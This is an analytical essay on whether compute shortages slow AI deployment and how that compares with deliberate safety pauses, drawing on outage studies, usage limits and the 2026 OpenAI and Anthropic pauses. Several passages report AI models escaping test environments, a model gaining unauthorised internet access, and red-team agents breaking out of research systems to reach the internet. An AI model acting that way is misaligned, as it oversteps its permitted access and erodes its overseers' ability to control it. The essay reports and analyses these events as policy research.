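An outage removes access for a few hours at a time that customers didn't choose. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at AI, cloud and software companies in 2025 and 2026. Wu used it to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new programs and the trades they make. The main model is

log E(Y) = α + β₀H₀ + β₁H₁ + β₂H₂ + β₃H₃ + weekday + month,

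where Y is the number of accounts releasing a new trading program that day, H₀ is the number of hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on the same day, and H₁ to H₃ are the hours on each of the three days before. The effect of an eight-hour outage k days later is e^(8βₖ).

| Day | Accounts releasing a program, relative to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
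| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the four days combined, releases were about 15% below normal, with an interval for the decline from almost zero to 31%. A second way of calculating the interval also includes a small increase. Programmers may have only delayed the missing releases, and four days is too short a window to show whether they did.

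Existing programs traded at the normal rate during outages, so the fall in new ones was probably not due to quiet markets. The same people also released non-trading programs at nearly their usual rate. Wu takes this as a sign that the outages affected trading software in particular, but an AI outage should slow other programming too, unless most of the non-trading programs were routine. On Base, a cheaper blockchain built on top of Ethereum, traders created fewer programs during OpenAI's outages, but the number of new trading programs didn't fall in the hours of outages across all providers.

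Wu could not see which AI services the programmers used or whether they switched services during an outage. Outages caused by overloaded capacity are also likely to happen when demand is unusually high, so comparing those days with average ones would understate the loss. Overload caused 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause, but providers gave no cause in 95% of their status reports.

Wu also tracked new programs around six 2026 announcements about AI quotas and access and found no burst of releases afterwards. This is weak evidence that limits don't matter, because only a few days, all around one announcement, could be compared with enough normal days.

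Outages affect everyone for a few hours, while usage limits affect heavy users for months. People have little time to adapt to an outage, but they can rely on what they learned while using the AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A lasting limit gives people more time to find a substitute, but it may keep new users from learning as much.

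### What companies and statistical offices would have to publish

The main gaps are in data that companies already hold or could easily collect.

| Who | What they would publish | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Limits in tokens, the share of users who reach them and those users' share of all tokens | How much use a limit could affect |
| AI companies | Refused requests, time until users return and purchases of extra use | How much work users delayed, paid for or dropped |
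| Marketplaces for models | Each customer's use of every provider, without names | Switching |
| Cloud companies | Capacity requested, time until delivery and hours when chips were full | Whether customers were waiting for capacity |
| Statistical offices | Firms' spending on AI, and what they did when a limit or budget stopped them | Effects across the economy |

Wong proposes that providers record the price, the model, the customer's decision, the length of the answer and any delay each time they make a customer an offer. They should also record when their own system moved the customer to a weaker model, because counting that as the customer's choice would hide one kind of rationing.

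Providers could share much of this without revealing what customers wrote. Aubakirova and colleagues studied records of billions of requests made through OpenRouter. The records included each request's time, model, provider, number of tokens and speed, and whether the user cancelled it, but not its text. OpenRouter can follow a customer from one company's model to another's, which no single AI company can do. But its records don't cover use through subscriptions such as Claude Max, where most of the disputed limits apply.

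For cloud companies, the time between when a customer wanted capacity and when it arrived would measure the shortage better than the value of signed contracts.

Statistical offices mostly ask whether a firm uses AI. They could also ask whether a price, limit or waiting list had stopped any work in the past month, and whether the firm then waited, paid, switched or gave up. They would have to keep the wording the same from year to year, which the US Census Bureau did not do with its AI question in 2025.

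### Results that would favour each view

If scarce capacity is holding deployment back, raising usage limits should increase capped users' total AI use across all providers, and the increase should last for months. Customers who lose access would mostly give up the work rather than move it to another provider. The shortfall in deployment should also widen over time, as it does when capacity grows more slowly than demand.

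If falling costs stop compute constraints from slowing deployment, the shortfall in deployment should shrink even while token limits stay the same, because better models do more work per token. New data centres could also shrink the shortfall. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare jobs that a cheap model can do with jobs that need the newest model. If the shortfall shrinks only for jobs that a cheap model can do, cheaper models are the likelier cause, since new capacity should help both kinds of job.

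If the pace of deployment depends mainly on how quickly organisations change, giving firms unlimited tokens should hardly affect how many of them adopt AI or how many departments use it. The software company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited tokens, but there was no similar company with a limit to compare it with. A better test would offer firms free tokens, help with reorganising, both or neither, chosen at random. Suppose that after a year, free tokens alone had raised AI use by 5%, help alone by 30%, and both together by 80%. Reorganising would then matter more at first, but compute would become much more important once firms had reorganised. A trial of free tokens alone would have missed most of the effect of compute.

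## How market-driven slowing differs from deliberate restraint

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it couldn't keep up with demand for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, noted that the company's computing power had grown 9.5-fold since 2023. News emerged the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with staff whether to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

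The sign-up freeze was market-driven slowing because OpenAI lacked the chips to serve customers it would otherwise have accepted. In a safety pause, which is deliberate restraint, the company would hold back work it had the chips to do.

The freeze did little to stop people from using Astra. Existing subscribers kept their access, and new customers could buy a cheaper plan or pay by the token, according to Business Today's *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions*.

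### Could scarcity take the place of an agreement?

Albergotti suggested that the compute shortage might lead to better technology, because it forces companies to choose their projects carefully. Someone could extend his argument, though he did not, to claim that the shortage could replace safety measures. On that view, nobody needs to negotiate a slowdown if scarcity slows deployment, slower deployment reduces the dangers of AI, and the shortage lasts as long as the dangers do.

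A chip shortage has practical advantages over an agreement to slow down. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that an agreed pause would hold only if all the leading companies joined and there were a credible way to show that they had slowed. A company can't secretly use chips it can't get, whether or not it would have agreed to a pause. A shortage can also slow companies before politicians act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

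Scarcity probably does slow deployment among heavy users, though nobody has measured by how much. Whether this makes AI safer depends on the danger in question. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists the dangers of economic disruption, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and loss of control over AI systems.

Slower deployment helps most with economic disruption. If a company can afford to use agents for only a third of the work that agents could do, its staff have more time to retrain or find other jobs.

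Market-driven slowing helps much less with misuse, because a market gives scarce computing to whoever will pay most for it. Suppose a provider can serve 100 units of work but customers want 130. Of these, 80 are for answering emails and are worth $2 each to the buyers, 49 are for programming and are worth $10 each, and one is for a criminal who breaks into company networks and would pay $50. If the provider raises its price to $2, the 30 units that drop out will all be for emails. Demand falls by 23%, but the criminal is unaffected. Scarcity would stop a criminal only if the attack needed so much computing that it became unprofitable.

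Loss of control can begin inside an AI company, before customers are involved. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment. Usage limits on customers would not have prevented this. Amodei's other main worry is that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and this too happens mostly inside the companies.

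A shortage also won't necessarily last as long as the danger from AI does. The data centre that let Anthropic loosen its usage limits in May did not make its models safer. High prices reward anyone who adds capacity, so a severe shortage encourages the investment that will end it. A shortage could also outlast the danger. If researchers made AI safe next year, a hospital that wanted to use it might still have to wait for chips.

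### Research and customers compete for the same chips

An AI company that runs short of compute can choose who goes without. The 60% share for research that Heim mentioned to Scientific American includes both testing ideas and training finished models.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, but its researchers and its customers each want 60, so it is 20 units short. If it shares the shortage equally, each group gets 50 units, or 83% of what it wants. If it protects research, the researchers get all 60 units they want and the customers get 40, or 67%. In the second case, customers would face severe rationing, but the shortage would not slow the company's development of new models.

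Companies have reasons to protect the compute they use for research. Heim said that they want more capable systems so that they can raise more money and eventually build AI that matches human abilities in all areas. But they also want to earn money now, and customers' payments help to buy the next data centre. A company that gave its customers too little compute for long would have less for research later.

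Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that leading companies could increase the compute they train models with fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. A short calculation shows why this can't go on for long. If training compute grows by a factor T each year and total compute by a factor G, a company that starts with a share s in training can keep going for

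ln(1/s) / ln(T/G) years.

Based on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. With T at 5, OpenAI would go from an assumed starting share of 20% to 100% in about two years, or from 50% to 100% in ten months. In practice it would have to stop sooner, because at 100% it would have no compute left for customers or experiments. Epoch AI later estimated growth of about fourfold a year, this time also accounting for better chips. At that rate, the shift from 20% could last about seven years.

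Scarce chips may still slow development eventually. Epoch expects companies to run fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new methods harder to find. Newman raises the same possibility in Second Thoughts.

Compute could become a more important limit on AI progress if AI takes over the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic expects that the supply of compute would then set the pace of progress almost entirely, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the strongest argument for relying on scarcity, because a shortage of chips would limit the process that worries Amodei most. But each chip would also be worth more in research, so companies would have a strong reason to move chips away from customers, and deployment might slow sharply while development sped up.

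### Calls for restraint in 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They did not ask for a pause, but urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that no single company or country can slow the pace alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support.

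Amodei went further in September and said companies must improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

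Amodei also said companies would use the time to improve their monitoring and security, make models behave as intended, learn what happens inside them and test them better, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A chip shortage doesn't commit companies to any of this work. It gives engineers a reason to make models cheaper to run, which helps AI spread.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones.

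Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be deliberate, but like a usage limit, it would slow the public's access to the strongest models while the companies went on using them.

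### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model.

| Decision | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks for training aimed at deployment |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
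| Anthropic delays training its next model from November to January | Precaution, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | To slow recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each model |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In September the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause applied to training and to OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. A usage limit does roughly the opposite, restricting customers but not research.

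OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, when it judged its repairs good enough. Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a review earlier in the year by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

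Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait will set its research back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. At that rate, researchers who worked without any AI for 14 days would lose about seven days of progress, and those who kept the older model would lose less.

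Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would take another six generations of Claude to reach the level that alarms him. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, which would delay progress by at most about 42 days if AI only doubles the speed of research. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by at most six to nine months, still less than the extra year that Amodei wants. The delay would be longer if each new model sped up research much more than the last. Whatever its effect on the overall pace, a wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps to build another.

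A pause in training could even speed up deployment, since it frees chips. In the earlier example, a company with 60 units in research could move 20 of them to customers during the pause, enough to meet all their demand. Customers would lose those units when training resumed.

### Who decides, and when the slowing ends

Nobody decides how long a shortage lasts. It depends on chipmakers, power companies, lenders and customers, each of whom has other aims.

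Deliberate restraint requires someone to decide on it, so people can ask whether the right person is in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, his company was ahead and about to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had told Scientific American earlier in 2026 that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

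Outside evaluators could partly answer this objection, but Amodei describes their job as checking, reporting and helping to assess models, so the company would still decide whether to stop. thezvi adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to organise a pause when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could agree in advance to pause together, or appoint one auditor and all pause if any company's model failed its tests. The law could also require them to test and pause. In all four, companies resume only once they meet safety thresholds. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary and each company acted alone, so they are closest to the first arrangement, which is the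 weakest.

A threshold needs something to measure. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed basing thresholds partly on perplexity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Different companies divide text into tokens differently, so regulators would need a common text and a common unit to compare them. The measure also shows how capable a model is and not how safe. Altman and Brockman would therefore require companies to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability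 to monitor what the model does.

### What rivals do

When a company runs short of chips, its rivals try to win its customers and all of them try to buy more capacity, whereas a company that chooses to pause alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause hurt their company's competitive position, and that such decisions are hard to make without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

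Unlike a compute shortage, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, even if their motive is safety. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination will need government support, possibly including limited exemptions from those laws.

Governments have not been eager to help with a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. According to Amodei, the White House has since published an accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though neither requires anyone to slow down.

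If Chinese companies don't slow down too, the time American companies could gain by slowing down depends on the size of their lead. Newman puts Chinese models about eight months behind. If American companies reached some dangerous level of ability a year later than planned and Chinese companies kept to their own schedule, the Chinese companies would reach it four months before the American ones. But Newman says Chinese developers partly rely on American models, for example to generate training data, so a slowdown in America might slow them too. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, which would leave more room for caution.

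### Mythos, chip exports and the Texas grid

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not offer its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Commentators have suggested both safety and a shortage of compute as reasons. Newman describes the model as astonishingly good at finding security flaws, which attackers could exploit. Anthropic was rationing Claude Code at about the same time, and a powerful new model would have needed many chips.

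The choice of users suggests that Anthropic restricted Mythos for safety. According to Newman, people outside the company could use the model only for cybersecurity. A company that merely lacked chips could have sold it to anyone, for any purpose, at a very high price. The restriction was also still in force when Newman wrote, after Anthropic had arranged to take over the first Colossus data centre. This timing is only weak evidence, because the new chips may not have been enough. Anthropic may also have had both reasons, and a company short of chips would probably rather talk about safety than about the shortage. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos, so the restriction slowed deployment much more than development.

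US export controls on AI chips deliberately create scarcity, but they slow another country. They limit how heavily China can use AI and also keep its companies from training the most advanced models, according to Newman. They therefore affect both research and customers.

Export controls also show how far people can evade a physical shortage. Newman says smuggled chips fill many of China's AI data centres. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls will push China to develop its own chips. Newman replies that China has been trying to do that for years anyway, and already forbids its companies to use imported chips where domestic ones are available.

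Export controls don't necessarily slow AI worldwide. Suppose manufacturers make 100 chips, of which Chinese companies would have bought 20. If the controls cut this to five smuggled chips, the other 15 go to buyers elsewhere, who can train and serve more. The safety case for the controls is that they protect the American lead, which makes it less risky for American companies to slow down. Amodei wants to keep them partly for this reason. On this view, scarcity in China makes restraint in America easier but doesn't replace it. However, the controls may also make China less willing to join an agreement, as *Global Times*'s reaction suggests.

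Texas's pause on approving grid connections for data centres is harder to classify as market-driven or deliberate. A government made the decision, but if its aim was to protect the electricity supply, any slowing of AI is a side effect. The pause does not affect data centres that are already running, and large new ones take two or three years to build, so customers would not notice for some time. A company could also build in another state or generate its own power. If many states paused approvals, the effect on AI could be large. Newman lists a serious ban on data centres, driven by popular distrust of AI, among the few events that could change the technology's course. Even under such a ban, each company could still decide whether its researchers or its customers got less computing power.

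### What happens when the slowing ends

When a shortage ends, AI use can return to the level it would otherwise have reached, or rise above it for a while as people finish work they had put off. Suppose customers have been using 70 units a month instead of 100 for three months. Ignoring growth, returning to 100 is a 43% increase. If they postponed half of the 90 missing units and make up that use over the next three months, use rises to 115 units a month, a 64% increase, before it settles at 100.

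There is some evidence of a return to normal but little of a surge beyond it. Italian programmers' output returned to roughly its usual level after the ChatGPT ban and did not rise above it. Azure's growth picked up after Microsoft added capacity, which also fits a return to normal. Even a return to normal can matter for safety, because employers and regulators would have less time to adjust than if use had grown steadily. If unconstrained use grows tenfold a year, a jump of 43% puts almost two months of growth into the time customers take to use the new chips.

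A company that pauses training can also make up lost time afterwards, because new chips keep arriving during the pause. If computing power grows fourfold a year, as Epoch estimates, a company that pauses for d days resumes with 4^(d/365) times its earlier computing power. The table applies this to a training run that would have taken 90 days, and assumes that the run speeds up in proportion to the computing power available when it starts.

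| Length of pause | Computing power on resuming | Length of the run | How late the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.04 times | 86 days | 7 days |
| 6 weeks | 1.17 times | 77 days | 29 days |
| 6 months | 2 times | 45 days | 137 days |
| 1 year | 4 times | 23 days | 298 days |

By this estimate, the company recovers about a third of the time lost to a short pause and less than a fifth of the time lost to a year-long one. It would recover more if its researchers spent the pause planning better experiments, and less if it couldn't divide the work among the extra chips.

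The company could instead keep to a 90-day run and train a larger model. After a year's pause it could use four times as much compute, and the model might improve on the last one by much more than its engineers had prepared for. Amodei has suggested checkpoints, where the developer of a model that reaches a certain level of ability must show that it is safe before advancing it. Checkpoints would handle such a jump better than a pause of fixed length, because a larger model would reach them sooner.

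OpenAI was selling new versions of Astra by November, a few weeks after it resumed training. Nobody outside the company knows when it would have released them without the pause, so the releases are weak evidence that it made up the lost time. Anthropic's delay will be easier to judge, because the company has said that training should have begun in November. If its next model is released less than six weeks late, Anthropic will have made up some of the time, but outsiders can check this only if it also publishes the release date it had planned.
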